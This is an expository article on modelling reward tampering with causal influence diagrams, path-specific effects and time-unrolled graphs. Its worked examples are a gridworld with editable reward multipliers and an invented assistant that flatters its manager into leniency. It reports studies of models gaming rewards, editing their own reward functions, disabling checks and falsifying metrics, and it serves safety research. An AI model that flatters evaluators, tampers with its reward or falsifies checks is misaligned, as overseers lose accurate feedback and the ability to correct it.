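# Time-unrolled causal influence diagrams for reward tampering under agent–evaluator feedback

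## What is tampering with an evaluator, and how can a causal diagram show it?

In reinforcement learning, an AI system called the agent acts, an evaluator returns a number called the reward, and training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more frequent. The evaluator may be a person who rates answers, a reward model (a second neural network trained to imitate such ratings) or a short program that counts points. The term also covers the evaluator's standards, which can change. Textbook treatments mostly place the evaluator out of the agent's reach. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a test platform that drops this assumption, because an agent that operates in the same world as its human supervisors, or as the computer that runs its reward function, can corrupt either of them.

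Reward tampering is inappropriate influence by the agent on the process that produces its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea in detail by distinguishing the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task its designers had in mind. The two can differ without any tampering, because an agent may exploit a flaw in a badly written reward while leaving the evaluator unchanged. Researchers call this behaviour specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe it as satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, like a student who copies someone else's homework to get the mark.

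Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, measured such a gap by testing language models in small grid worlds that keep a hidden score of intended performance alongside the observed reward. One world has a hazardous shortcut and a supervisor who is only sometimes present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden score, because it took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. This is gaming, because the model did not change how the scoring worked.

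Language models have also rewritten the scoring itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, describes a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues in which models were trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. In under one per cent of trials, the models then edited their own reward function, which they had not been trained to do. The training was artificial, and the review leaves open whether models would do the same under natural conditions. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites further cases of agents that disable the checks on their work or falsify intermediate metrics. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, but this has since changed.

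### A gridworld with an editable reward

The running example of Everitt and colleagues is a gridworld, a board of square cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time and pushes objects by walking into them. The board holds rocks and diamonds and has a goal area. The designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. At time t the agent receives

R_t = E_diamond,t × (diamonds in goal area) + E_rock,t × (rocks in goal area).

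Each multiplier is either +1 or −1 and has its own tile on the board. Its sign flips when the agent stands on that tile. Another tile represents the user, and when the agent visits it, both multipliers are set to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Together, the two multipliers make up the evaluator state, E, which is the part of the evaluator that can change (Everitt and colleagues write it as Θ). Both multipliers start with the wrong sign, so the agent gains reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds.

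Suppose the agent can reach one diamond and one rock. Three ways of playing then lead to these rewards per time step:

| What the agent does | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, delivers the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Walks around the user, delivers the rock | 1 | −1 |
| Walks around the user, flips the diamond multiplier, delivers both | 2 | 0 |

The last row shows the optimal behaviour of an ordinary agent, which maximises the sum of its observed rewards. The agent makes both multipliers +1 and collects everything.

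Everitt and colleagues define tampering by two conditions under which the designers expect the reward function to end up correct. The agent must not walk around the user or step on the multiplier tiles. Breaking either condition counts as tampering. The first is easy to overlook because an agent that walks around the user only prevents a wrong evaluator from being corrected, without touching the evaluator itself.

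Visiting the user also changes E, and the designers want it to. The definition of tampering therefore has to require that the agent's change to the evaluator be "inappropriate". An observer who did not know that two of the tiles stand for a reward function would just see an agent taking a detour. Everitt and colleagues accept that nobody can identify this kind of tampering until someone has labelled part of the environment as the evaluator.

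### From causal graphs to influence diagrams

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, each running from a cause to something it directly affects. The graph is "acyclic", meaning that no chain of arrows leads back to where it began. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) give a stock example in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*: a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, which leads the security company to call. Someone who sets off the alarm by hand will get the call but won't put a burglar in the house, because forcing a variable to a value can affect only the variables downstream of it.

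A structural causal model adds the quantities that the graph lacks. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses Judea Pearl's definition, in which each variable's value is a function of the values of its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and its own noise term, and the noise terms are independent of one another. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. Y_x is the value Y takes under this intervention.

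A causal influence diagram is a causal graph of a situation in which an agent makes choices. It has three types of node:

- decision nodes, for the agent's choices;
- utility nodes, for the quantities whose expected sum the agent maximises;
- chance nodes, for everything else.

Arrows into a decision node, called information links, show what the agent can observe when it chooses. In the 2019 paper's example, a system recommends a calorie intake (the decision) to improve a user's fitness (the utility). The best intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the system cannot observe. It can observe the step count from a fitness tracker, so the diagram has an information link to the decision from step count but not from physical activity.

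A decision node has no function until the agent adopts a policy, which is a rule that maps observations to choices. Once the policy is specified, the diagram and its functions form an ordinary structural causal model, in which any question about interventions is well defined. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists reward tampering, deception and manipulation among the safety problems that researchers have modelled with frameworks of this kind.

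A causal diagram of a single move in the gridworld needs four nodes. The agent's action A affects the positions of the objects S and the evaluator state E, and both S and E affect the reward R. The agent can therefore affect its reward by doing the task, along the path A → S → R, or by tampering with the evaluator, along the path A → E → R.

### What a path in the diagram proves

This kind of diagram is mainly useful for ruling out an incentive to tamper. If no chain of arrows runs from the agent's decision through E to a reward, the agent cannot gain by influencing E, whatever functions relate the variables. Either its decision cannot affect E, or E cannot affect the reward.

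An agent may have no incentive to tamper even when the diagram has a path through E. An arrow from E to R permits the reward to depend on E, but the function behind the arrow may ignore E. Everitt and colleagues mention such an exception to their own argument. If the reward function already gives the maximum in every state, the path through E remains, but the agent has no reason to tamper. *Agent Incentives* shows that, in a diagram with one decision, an incentive to control a variable (an "instrumental control incentive") is possible if and only if some directed path from the decision to a utility node passes through that variable. "Possible" means that at least one choice of functions for that diagram produces the incentive, though others may not. The diagram also doesn't show the relative strength of incentives, as Everitt and colleagues concede in the same paper, so a weak incentive to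 tamper looks the same as a strong one.

A causal diagram can distinguish tampering from similar behaviour because tampering requires a path from the agent's decision, through the evaluator, to the agent's utility. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) models an evaluator as a node E with an arrow into the agent's utility, which is 1 if the agent's answer matches what the evaluator believes is correct and 0 otherwise. When the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, the agent's best policy is to repeat them. This is dishonest, but it isn't tampering, because the agent exploits the evaluator's errors without causing them, so there is no path from its decision to E.

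This analysis is only as good as the arrows in the diagram. Leaving out an arrow means claiming that one thing has no direct effect on another. If a modeller forgets that an answer can flatter the person who rates it, the diagram will rule out flattery as a way to get a higher rating.

### How much of an effect runs through the evaluator

If the path exists and the functions are known, the next step is to find how much of the action's effect on reward goes through it. Pearl (2013) provided a way to do this in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first presented in 2001. One of his examples comes from employment law. An applicant's sex may affect hiring both directly and through qualifications. In a discrimination case, the employer is responsible only for the direct effect, so the court needs to separate it from the indirect one.

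Holding the intermediate variables fixed isolates the direct part of a cause's effect but not the indirect part, because the direct arrow has no variable on it to hold fixed. Pearl instead switches off arrows and leaves the variables free. A path-specific effect is the part of a cause's effect that travels along chosen arrows while all the other arrows carry the values of a default case.

To define a path-specific effect, we choose a default value x* for the cause, a new value x to compare with it, and the arrows to include. We compute the value every variable would have under x*. We then rebuild the model so that each function receives current values along the included arrows and the stored default values along the excluded ones. The path-specific effect is the total effect of changing the cause from x* to x in this rebuilt model.

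In Pearl's example, X affects Z and W, Z affects W and Y, and W affects Y. To isolate the route X → Z → W → Y, he computes W using the default value x* for X, and Y using the default value of Z. Z therefore has its new value when he computes W and its old value when he computes Y. No physical experiment could set Z to both values at once, so the effect has to be calculated inside a model, which requires the functions as well as the graph.

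Now take an invented case with an evaluator in it. An agent either does nothing (A = 0, the default) or acts (A = 1). Acting adds 2 to the reward directly and 1 to the evaluator state, and each unit of evaluator state adds 3 to the reward:

E = A

R = 2A + 3E

If the agent acts, E becomes 1 and R becomes 2 + 3 = 5. Under the default both are 0, so the agent gains 5 in total. If the direct arrow carries the default action while E responds to the actual one, R = 2·0 + 3·1 = 3, which is the part of the gain that comes through the changed evaluator. If the direct arrow carries the actual action while E stays at its default value, R = 2·1 + 3·0 = 2, which is the direct part.

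The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect here because the equations are linear, but Pearl shows that in general they need not. If E = A still holds but the reward becomes R = 5·A·E, the action earns reward only when the evaluator has also shifted. The total effect is still 5, but the direct effect is 5·1·0 = 0 and the effect through the evaluator is 5·0·1 = 0. The evaluator's contribution is therefore 0 when calculated this way, but 5 when calculated by subtracting the direct effect from the total. Pearl gives a medical example in which a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the treatment works only with aspirin. By this definition, the treatment has no direct effect on that patient, although it cures them. Anyone reporting the share of an effect that ran through the evaluator has to state which of the two calculations they used.

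The measured effect also depends on the default action. If the agent has no option to do nothing and the default already flatters the rater, an action that flatters the rater just as much shows no effect through the evaluator.

### Judging influence by its route

Like the court's test for hiring, a path-based test for tampering depends on how an influence reaches the outcome. Influence on the reward counts as tampering if it passes through the evaluator state. In the linear example, 2 units of the gain are legitimate and 3 count as tampering.

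The advantage is that nobody has to list the forbidden acts. Such a list would be short for the gridworld (keep off these two tiles, do not walk around the user), but it would never be complete for an agent that can run commands on a computer or talk for an hour with the person who rates it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe a related difficulty in specifying goals. Designers who want to protect users' preferences could in principle reward the agent for leaving users with good ones, but someone would then have to specify which preferences are good. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easily harmed by deliberate action. They prefer to remove the agent's incentive to control that part at all, by training on an objective that leaves out effects through it.

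They also point out that a penalty for tampering may fail if the delicate part is the reward function itself, because an agent that changes the function may remove the penalty too.

However, a causal path through E does not by itself distinguish correction from corruption. In the gridworld, visiting the user raises or lowers the reward through E, just as visiting the multiplier tiles does. This difficulty always arises with human evaluators. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues, 2023) observes that people have to see what an agent did before they can rate it, so the agent's behaviour always has some influence on them. A modeller has to decide which part of that influence is ordinary evaluation and which part is a change in the evaluator's standards, and include only the second in E. This is a smaller task than listing every forbidden act, but whether the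 diagram identifies tampering correctly depends on how well the modeller does it.

The examples above cover a single step, with one action, one evaluator state and one reward. Real evaluators keep their altered standards, and the scores they give next shape what the agent does next, which may alter the standards again. A diagram without time would show this as a loop, so the usual remedy is to draw a new copy of every variable at each time step. Everitt and colleagues remark in passing that cutting continuous time into fine enough steps should make little difference. That may be true of what an agent ends up doing, but it is less obvious for a verdict that depends on which arrows an influence passes along, because changing the length of the step changes the arrows. If people judge tampering from such a diagram, does their verdict stay the same when the time step is longer or shorter, and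 how much effort does it take them to reach it?

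## Why does feedback defeat a path-based test, and how does unrolling remove the loop?

An arrow from the evaluator back to the agent is enough to break the path-based method. Take an invented case in which a writing assistant produces drafts, a manager scores them, and the scores train the assistant. The assistant praises the manager's ideas, and the praise makes the manager more lenient. A lenient manager gives flattering drafts higher scores, so training produces more flattery. A developer who watches this for a week might write down two numbers: the assistant's average flattery B and the manager's average leniency E, each measured as a departure from its usual level. Suppose they obey

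B = 0.5E + u

E = 0.8B

where u is a push from outside, such as a new instruction to sound encouraging. The graph has an arrow from B to E and another from E to B. It is therefore not a causal influence diagram, which has to be acyclic.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives B = 0.4B + u, so B = u/0.6. One unit of u raises flattery by 1.67 and leniency by 0.8/(1 − 0.4) = 1.33. The first pass from flattery to leniency accounts for 0.8 of that 1.33. The extra leniency then raises flattery by 0.4, which raises leniency by another 0.32, and the next pass adds 0.128 to leniency. Together, all the passes after the first add 0.53, or 40 per cent of the total rise in leniency.

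The feedback stops if someone fixes the assistant's behaviour. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) analyses a linear pair of this kind and notes that fixing one variable removes its equation, which also removes the return path. If the developer filters every draft so that B is exactly 1, leniency rises by 0.8 and that rise has no effect on B. But an agent in training responds to its scores, and the developer wants to judge that response.

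### Why the loop has no path-specific effects

To isolate a path by Pearl's method, the modeller has to compute the variables one after another, causes before effects. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) writes the result as a nested expression. For a treatment A that affects an outcome Y through two intermediate variables, L and then M, the value of Y when only the route A → M → Y carries the new treatment a is

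Y(a′, L(a′), M(a, L(a′)))

where a′ is the default. The calculation starts from the innermost term: L under the default, then M from the new treatment and that value of L, then Y. For the assistant and the manager, the same procedure gives leniency as a function of flattery, which is a function of leniency, which is a function of flattery, and there is no innermost term to start from. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) defines path-specific effects by induction over the graph, which needs a starting point too. Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, state the requirement outright: path-specific effects built from nested counterfactuals assume a recursive model, meaning one without cycles.

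The two equations can be solved together, as above, without any order, but this gives only the total of 1.33 and no way to divide it by route. Every lap uses the same two arrows, so no choice of arrows includes the first lap and leaves out the second. If the arrow from E back to B carries its default value of 0, the effect of the push on leniency is 0.8, and if it carries the current value, the effect is 1.33. In an acyclic graph, the list of chosen paths determines which arrows to include. Here it does not, because a path that may not visit a variable twice leaves out the return arrow, and if repeat visits are allowed there are infinitely many paths.

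Gong and Zhu propose a different definition that can be applied to a loop. They keep two values for each variable, an actual one and one that responds only to influence along the chosen path. All arrows off the path carry actual values. Suppose u is actually 0 and the value 1 travels only along the path from u through B to E. Flattery is then 0.5 × 0 + 1 = 1 and leniency is 0.8. The definition therefore counts only the first pass and leaves the other 0.53 of the manager's leniency unassigned. Gong and Zhu say that their effects can be defined for cyclic models, but they do not pursue this because cycles bring complications.

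The missing division matters for a tampering verdict. Suppose the developer wants to count reward from the drafts as legitimate and reward from the manager's greater leniency as illegitimate. The push raises flattery by 1.67, but only 1 unit comes directly from the instruction. The other 0.67 arises because the manager's standards have already changed. The supposedly legitimate path therefore carries influence that has passed through the evaluator at least once.

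### What a cyclic model can still define

A model with a loop can still be useful, and *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) shows which properties of ordinary causal models it keeps. The basic problem is that the equations may have no solution, or more than one. For example, any number satisfies x₁ = x₂ and x₂ = x₁, while x₁ = x₂ + 1 and x₂ = x₁ contradict each other. The flattery example would have both problems if the coefficient 0.5 were 1.25. The first equation would become B = B + u, which no value satisfies when u is 1 and every value satisfies when u is 0. An intervention can also turn a model with one solution into one with none.

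Bongers and colleagues call a model simple if every subset of its equations has exactly one solution, given the remaining variables. A simple model gives unique answers to questions about observations, interventions and counterfactuals, and a modeller can remove variables from it without changing its predictions about the rest. The weekly model is simple, so the developer can ask what would happen if the manager's standards were frozen at their usual level (flattery would rise by 1 instead of 1.67), or what total effect the push has. These answers may be all that a developer needs to decide whether to freeze the standards, but they do not show which route an influence took around the loop.

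### Cycles come from variables that cover several times

Monday's flattery can make the manager more lenient on Tuesday, and Tuesday's leniency can produce more flattery on Wednesday. None of these events affects an earlier one. The graph has a loop only because B stands for the whole week's flattery and E for the whole week's leniency.

*The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this point. (A DAG is a directed acyclic graph.) If causes come before their effects, a cycle between two variables requires at least one of them to be what the paper calls composite, meaning that it refers to several times. In the paper's example, aspirin relieves a later headache, and a headache is a reason to take aspirin later. "Aspirin use" and "headaches" over a month can form a cycle because they cover many times, but one dose and one headache, each with its own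 time, cannot.

A composite variable can be an average, but Reisach and colleagues also count a variable that refers to one moment picked at random from several. For example, an auditor might read one draft from a random day of the week and test the manager's leniency on another random day. Each variable is a single measurement, but the draft sometimes comes before the test and sometimes after it, so across many such audits each variable can cause the other.

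This gives two reasons why a graph might have no loop. Reisach and colleagues call the first time-acyclicity, which holds when the latest moment covered by one variable always comes before the earliest moment covered by the other. Monday's flattery and Friday's leniency meet this condition, and we can tell without knowing anything more about the assistant or the manager. The second is effect-acyclicity, which holds when the time order would allow a cycle but one of the necessary effects is absent. The weekly averages would meet this condition if the developer trained the assistant only on Sunday nights and gave it no memory between drafts, because the manager's leniency on Tuesday could then not affect the assistant until the week was over. Reisach and colleagues mention a medical counterpart, a treatment plan that doctors do not adapt to the patient's symptoms.

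Effect-acyclicity is a claim about how the system works, and it can be false. Its strongest form says that one process can never affect the other, whatever the timing. For example, solar flares can cause power cuts, but not the reverse. An agent and the evaluator that trains it cannot have this relation, because the evaluator is meant to change what the agent does.

The distinction also shows that the one-step diagram of the gridworld is ambiguous. It has an arrow from the action A to the evaluator state E but none from E to A. The missing arrow could mean that this action happens before this evaluator state, which is trivially true, or that the evaluator never influences the agent, which is false for any agent in training. A reader can tell which is meant only from the time attached to each variable.

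Reisach and colleagues quote Pearl's objection that building time into causal models rules out in advance any case where the temporal order is not well defined. The two sides disagree less about feedback. Bongers and colleagues defend cyclic models but agree that the processes behind feedback are acyclic over time. In their account, cycles appear when a modeler approximates the process or describes only the equilibrium it settles into. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, likewise describes equilibrium models as compressed representations of what happens over time. A tampering verdict depends on the temporal detail that these models compress.

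### Building the unrolled diagram

Unrolling replaces each composite variable with one copy per time step. The modeller first decides which variables to copy. For reward tampering, these are usually the agent's action A, the state of the world S, the evaluator state E and the reward R. E includes anything about the evaluator that lasts from one step to the next and affects later scores.

The modeller next chooses the time step Δ and the horizon T. For the assistant, Δ could be one day and T one week, which gives n = T/Δ = 7 copies of each variable. The modeller must also fix the order of events within a step. Commonly, the world and the evaluator start in states S_t and E_t, the evaluator issues the reward R_t, the agent chooses A_t, and the world and the evaluator then move to S_{t+1} and E_{t+1}.

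The arrows follow from that order:

- S_t and E_t each have an arrow to R_t, because the score depends on what happened and on the current standards.
- A_t has arrows to S_{t+1} and E_{t+1}. An action can change the evaluator, but only the next copy of it.
- S_t has an arrow to S_{t+1}, and E_t has one to E_{t+1}, because both the world and a changed standard persist.
- S_t may have an arrow to E_{t+1} if the manager's standards respond to what is going on around them.

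The evaluator influences the agent through information links. If the agent sees its reward before it acts, the diagram has a link from R_t to A_t, and a change in E_t can reach A_t through R_t. In the standard setting of Everitt and colleagues, an agent that knows how the world and the rewards work bases its action on the current state alone. If parts of the reward function are hidden from the agent, earlier states, actions and rewards contain clues about them, so the diagram also needs links from these earlier nodes to the agent's action. All the reward nodes are utility nodes.

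The modeller can check the result by trying to list all the variables so that every arrow runs from an earlier entry to a later one. If such a list exists, the diagram is acyclic. The list also gives the order of computation that Pearl's method requires, which did not exist for the weekly loop.

Two assumptions keep the diagram manageable. Under the Markov property, the next state depends only on the current state and action. A manager who remembers a compliment from two weeks ago seems to violate this, but the modeller can restore the property by including the memory in E_t. Under stationarity, the rules of change are the same at every step, so the modeller can define one step and repeat it. A manager who grows strict at the end of each quarter violates stationarity unless the state includes the date. Everitt and colleagues point out that for an agent that interacts with the wider world,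 the state could be that of the whole universe, governed by physical laws that do not change over time. This makes both assumptions plausible, but nobody could write down such a state. In practice, the modeller has to leave things out and argue that they do not matter.

S_1 and E_1 have no earlier copies to depend on, so the modeller gives them a starting probability distribution. If an event before the first step shaped both the manager's standards and the state of the drafts, the two starting values are related, and a diagram that treats them as independent will attribute some of that relation to the wrong cause.

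### The weekly example, day by day

In the flattery example the assistant follows a fixed rule, so its flattery is an ordinary variable and not a decision. Suppose that the assistant writes by day, the manager's leniency adjusts in the evening, and training takes place overnight. With the same coefficients as before, the equations for day t are

B_t = 0.5E_{t−1} + u_t

E_t = 0.8B_t

with E_0 = 0. The arrow from B_t to E_t stays within one day, which is harmless because no arrow returns from E_t to B_t. If the push lasts all week, so that u_t = 1 every day, leniency approaches the value that the loop gave:

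| Day | Flattery B | Leniency E | Added to E that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 1.400 | 1.120 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 1.560 | 1.248 | 0.128 |
| 4 | 1.624 | 1.299 | 0.051 |
| 7 | 1.664 | 1.331 | 0.003 |

In the unrolled diagram, each pass around the loop is a separate chain of arrows. Leniency on day 3 is 1.248, of which 0.8 comes from the push on the same day, 0.32 from the push on day 2 along B_2 → E_2 → B_3 → E_3, and 0.128 from the push on day 1 through both earlier evenings. Because each chain has its own arrows, a path-specific effect can include one chain and exclude another. The developer can now say that 0.448 of the leniency on day 3, the sum of the contributions from days 1 and 2, passed through the manager's already altered standards.

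Unrolling also distinguishes a lasting instruction to sound encouraging from one that applies only on day 1. With the one-day instruction, leniency is 0.8 that evening, then 0.32, then 0.128, and so on toward zero. Over all the days, these amounts also add up to 1.33. The 1.33 from the weekly equations could therefore be either the level that leniency reaches under a lasting instruction or the total that a one-day instruction adds, and readers cannot tell which from the loop alone.

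The value 1.33 also differs from the true average for the week. The seven daily values average 1.21, because leniency takes a few days to build up. If the assistant and the manager went around the loop once an hour instead, the weekly mean would be 1.328. The weekly equations are thus an approximation that works when each pass around the loop is short compared with the week.

The weekly equations can also give badly wrong answers. If the coefficient is 2 instead of 0.5, so that training strongly amplifies flattery, the equations still have exactly one solution, in which the push lowers leniency by 1.33. But day by day, leniency rises from 0.8 to 2.08 to 4.13 and keeps growing. The altered model is still simple in the sense of Bongers and colleagues, so its answers are well defined, but the process never approaches them.

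Unrolling a loop doesn't always require copying every variable. Reisach and colleagues unroll a loop in which poor sleep leads to more caffeine and caffeine later disturbs sleep. Their sleep variable averages three measurements, two early and one late. Splitting it into sleep before the caffeine and sleep after it removes the cycle without changing the caffeine variable. They note two drawbacks. Unrolling needs measurements at a finer resolution, which a developer who logged only weekly averages does not have. It may also change what the model is about, since sleep before caffeine and sleep after it are different quantities, and the earlier sleep may well influence both caffeine and later sleep.

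### Two published templates

Most research on reward tampering starts from processes already divided into steps. Everitt and colleagues use a decision process with a modifiable reward function, such as the gridworld with editable multipliers. Farquhar and colleagues use a "delicate T-step process", where T is the number of steps, not a length of time. Both templates include a copy of the evaluator state at every step, with its influence directed forward, but they allow different arrows.

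| | Everitt and colleagues | Farquhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What stands for the evaluator state | The parameters of the reward function in use | Part of the delicate state, which may also hold users' beliefs or a market price |
| Intended reward | A separate variable, fixed over time | No separate variable |
| What the next evaluator state depends on | The current one, the intended reward, the world and the action | The current delicate state, the rest of the world and the action |
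| Direct influence of the evaluator state on the world | Ruled out by assumption in their results on safer agents | Allowed, unless the modeller removes the arrow |
| What the reward may depend on | The current world and evaluator state | The world and delicate state before and after the step, and the action |

Everitt and colleagues include a fixed variable for the intended reward, so they can represent a user who corrects the evaluator by moving its next state towards that reward. The template of Farquhar and colleagues doesn't distinguish a correction from any other change in the delicate state.

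The difference in the fourth row has larger consequences. If the evaluator is a program that only computes scores, we can reasonably assume that its parameters do not affect the world directly. But a manager who has become lenient may also give the assistant more interesting work or stop checking its sources. This adds the path A_1 → E_2 → S_3 → R_3, along which the changed evaluator improves the agent's later circumstances as well as its later scores. A modeller who uses Everitt and colleagues' template for a human evaluator would miss this path. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, for example when an agent wants to change its own reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

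Farquhar and colleagues' templates also have the agent observe the delicate state before each action. That suits a multiplier tile on a board but not a manager's private standards. For states that the agent can't fully observe, they suggest splitting each state into an observed and an unobserved part, with information links only from the observed part.

### Cutting continuous time

Neither template explains where the steps come from. *Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (Boeken and Mooij, 2024) begins with continuous time. Each variable is an entire curve, such as the manager's leniency at every moment from Monday to Sunday. Curves can influence each other, so a graph of them may contain loops, as the graph of weekly averages does.

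Boeken and Mooij's time-splitting operation cuts the curves at chosen moments. A cut at noon on Wednesday splits the leniency and flattery curves into three variables each: the curve before noon, the value at noon and the curve after noon. Later pieces can depend on earlier ones but not the other way round. They prove that the operation loses no information, because rejoining the pieces gives back the original model.

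Time-splitting alone does not produce an acyclic diagram. The pieces of the flattery and leniency curves before Wednesday noon each cover many moments, so they can still influence each other, however finely the curves are cut. Values at single moments don't have this problem, because flattery at noon and leniency at noon can each depend on the other's earlier values without forming a cycle. To get a diagram like those in the templates, the modeller has to keep the single moments and drop the stretches between them. Boeken and Mooij call this subsampling, and it loses information.

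### Loops that survive within a step

Copying variables removes a loop only if the feedback takes at least one step to come round. Suppose that the manager and the assistant exchange dozens of messages a day, and that the assistant adjusts its tone as it goes. If B_t and E_t are daily averages, some of the feedback happens within the day:

B_t = 0.2E_t + 0.3E_{t−1} + u_t

E_t = 0.8B_t

The diagram now has seven copies of each variable, with a loop between B_t and E_t on each day. With u_t = 1, leniency on the first day is 0.8/(1 − 0.16) = 0.952. The first pass supplies 0.8, and further passes on the same day supply the rest. Leniency then rises to 1.224 and 1.302, toward the same 1.33. The daily totals are close to those in the table, but the developer cannot split the 0.952 by route, for the same reason that nobody could split the 1.33. By the rule of Reisach and colleagues, this is because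 the daily averages are still composite.

For curves in continuous time, Boeken and Mooij distinguish dependence on another variable's strict past from dependence that may include its value at the same instant. They show that the systems of stochastic differential equations they study (equations for processes under continual random disturbance) have a unique solution if no loop contains an instantaneous dependence and the functions meet some conditions on how fast they grow.

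A modeller who finds a loop within a step can shorten the step until each variable covers one move by one party. This works well when the agent and the evaluator take turns. If the manager scores each draft before the assistant writes the next, a step of one draft and one score has a clear order of events. When training happens in batches, each batch is another natural step. The assistant's learned parameters stay fixed while a batch is being collected, so the manager's leniency cannot alter them until the batch ends. But the graph is acyclic only because that effect is absent, and it stops being acyclic if the assistant can read the manager's earlier comments within the batch and adapt to them without training.

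Merging B_t and E_t into a single node also makes the diagram acyclic, but the diagram then no longer separates the agent's behaviour from the evaluator's standards, a distinction needed to judge tampering. Keeping the loop and treating each day as a small cyclic model preserves both variables and gives well-defined total effects, but it provides no paths within the day.

Some interactions cannot be divided into turns. When a voice assistant adjusts its tone while listening to the manager's reactions, the two influence each other at practically the same time. Reisach and colleagues give stock prices and gene expression as examples of interactions so fast that the variables of interest may be hard to unroll into a meaningful acyclic graph. A diagram with a step of a few milliseconds might have no loops, but each copy of E would describe the manager's state partway through a syllable, and it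 is doubtful that anyone could measure that state or would call it a standard.

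## How is a tampering verdict read from an unrolled diagram?

Once a modeller has chosen a time step and removed the loops, they can ask whether the agent tampers with its evaluator. This question has three versions that are easy to confuse. The graphical version asks whether any path from an action to a reward passes through a copy of the evaluator state, which the modeller can tell from the arrows alone. The quantitative version asks how much of the action's effect on reward travels along such paths, so the modeller also needs the functions relating the variables. The training version asks whether the agent would still have an incentive to influence the evaluator if its training objective excluded those paths.

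Suppose the writing assistant now chooses each day whether to flatter the manager (A_t = 1) or write a plain draft (A_t = 0). Compliments take up space, so a flattering draft has quality 1 and a plain one has quality 2. Each flattering draft makes the manager one unit more lenient for good, and each unit of leniency adds 3 to every later score:

S_{t+1} = 2 − A_t

E_{t+1} = E_t + A_t

R_t = S_t + 3E_t

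The manager's leniency starts at E_1 = 0, and the assistant writes two drafts, which earn R_2 and R_3. The diagram contains the path A_1 → E_2 → R_2, so the graphical verdict is that tampering may increase reward. If the second draft is plain either way, flattery in the first raises the total reward from 4 to 9. Flattery makes the first draft poorer, which lowers the total by 1, but it also makes the manager more lenient, which adds 6. The quantitative verdict is therefore that the evaluator contributes more than the entire net gain of 5. If the training objective leaves out that 6, flattery lowers the objective by 1, and the assistant has no reason to flatter.

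### The incentive to control the evaluator

The graphical verdict rests on the instrumental control incentive, which Everitt and colleagues define in *Agent Incentives*. Let D be the agent's decision, U its total utility and X some other variable. U_{X_d} is the utility the agent would get if X took the value it would have had under a different decision d, while everything else responded to the decision the agent actually made. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy, there is a situation pa that can occur and an alternative d for which

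E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa].

In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the definition by splitting the decision into two copies. One copy influences the world only through X, and the other influences it in every other way. The incentive exists if the first copy affects utility. The assistant's best first draft is the flattering one, which earns a total of 9. If the manager read that draft but ended up only as lenient as after a plain one, the total would be 3, so the assistant has the incentive. The definition requires only a difference, in either direction, so it also covers an agent whose best policy happens to annoy the manager and loses some reward that way.

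Under an older concept, an agent had an incentive to control X whenever it would benefit from being able to set X. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so. Almost any agent would benefit from an evaluator that always gave full marks, but the newer definition applies only to agents that can influence the evaluator.

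A diagram permits this incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node, which is the path condition described earlier. Such a path is sufficient because each variable on it could copy the one before, with everything else set to 0. The agent then receives a utility of 1 by choosing 1. If X instead took the value it would have had after a choice of 0, the later variables on the path would copy that 0 and the agent would receive a utility of 0.

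An unrolled diagram contains many copies of the evaluator state. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, states the criterion for a set of variables, so a modeller can test all the copies together. An incentive to tamper is possible if a path passes through any of them. In both published templates, an action can affect the next evaluator state, which affects the next reward. For an ordinary agent, the verdict is therefore almost always that an incentive to tamper is possible. The test is more useful for comparing agent designs, some of which remove the path.

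### From one decision to many

The path criterion is proved for diagrams with a single decision, but an unrolled diagram has a decision at every step. The usual workaround is to fix a policy for every decision except one, which turns the fixed decisions into ordinary variables.

The later policy affects the quantitative verdict. For the assistant's first draft, three policies for the second draft give:

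| Policy for the second draft | Total after a plain first draft | Total after a flattering first draft | Gain from flattery | Part through the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always plain | 4 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Always flattering | 6 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Flattering only if the manager is already lenient | 4 | 11 | 7 | 8 |

In the last row, the first compliment also causes the second. The second compliment lowers the quality of its draft by 1 and raises the score by 3 through leniency, which accounts for the extra 2. Anyone who reports how much of the reward came through the evaluator must therefore state which later behaviour they assumed.

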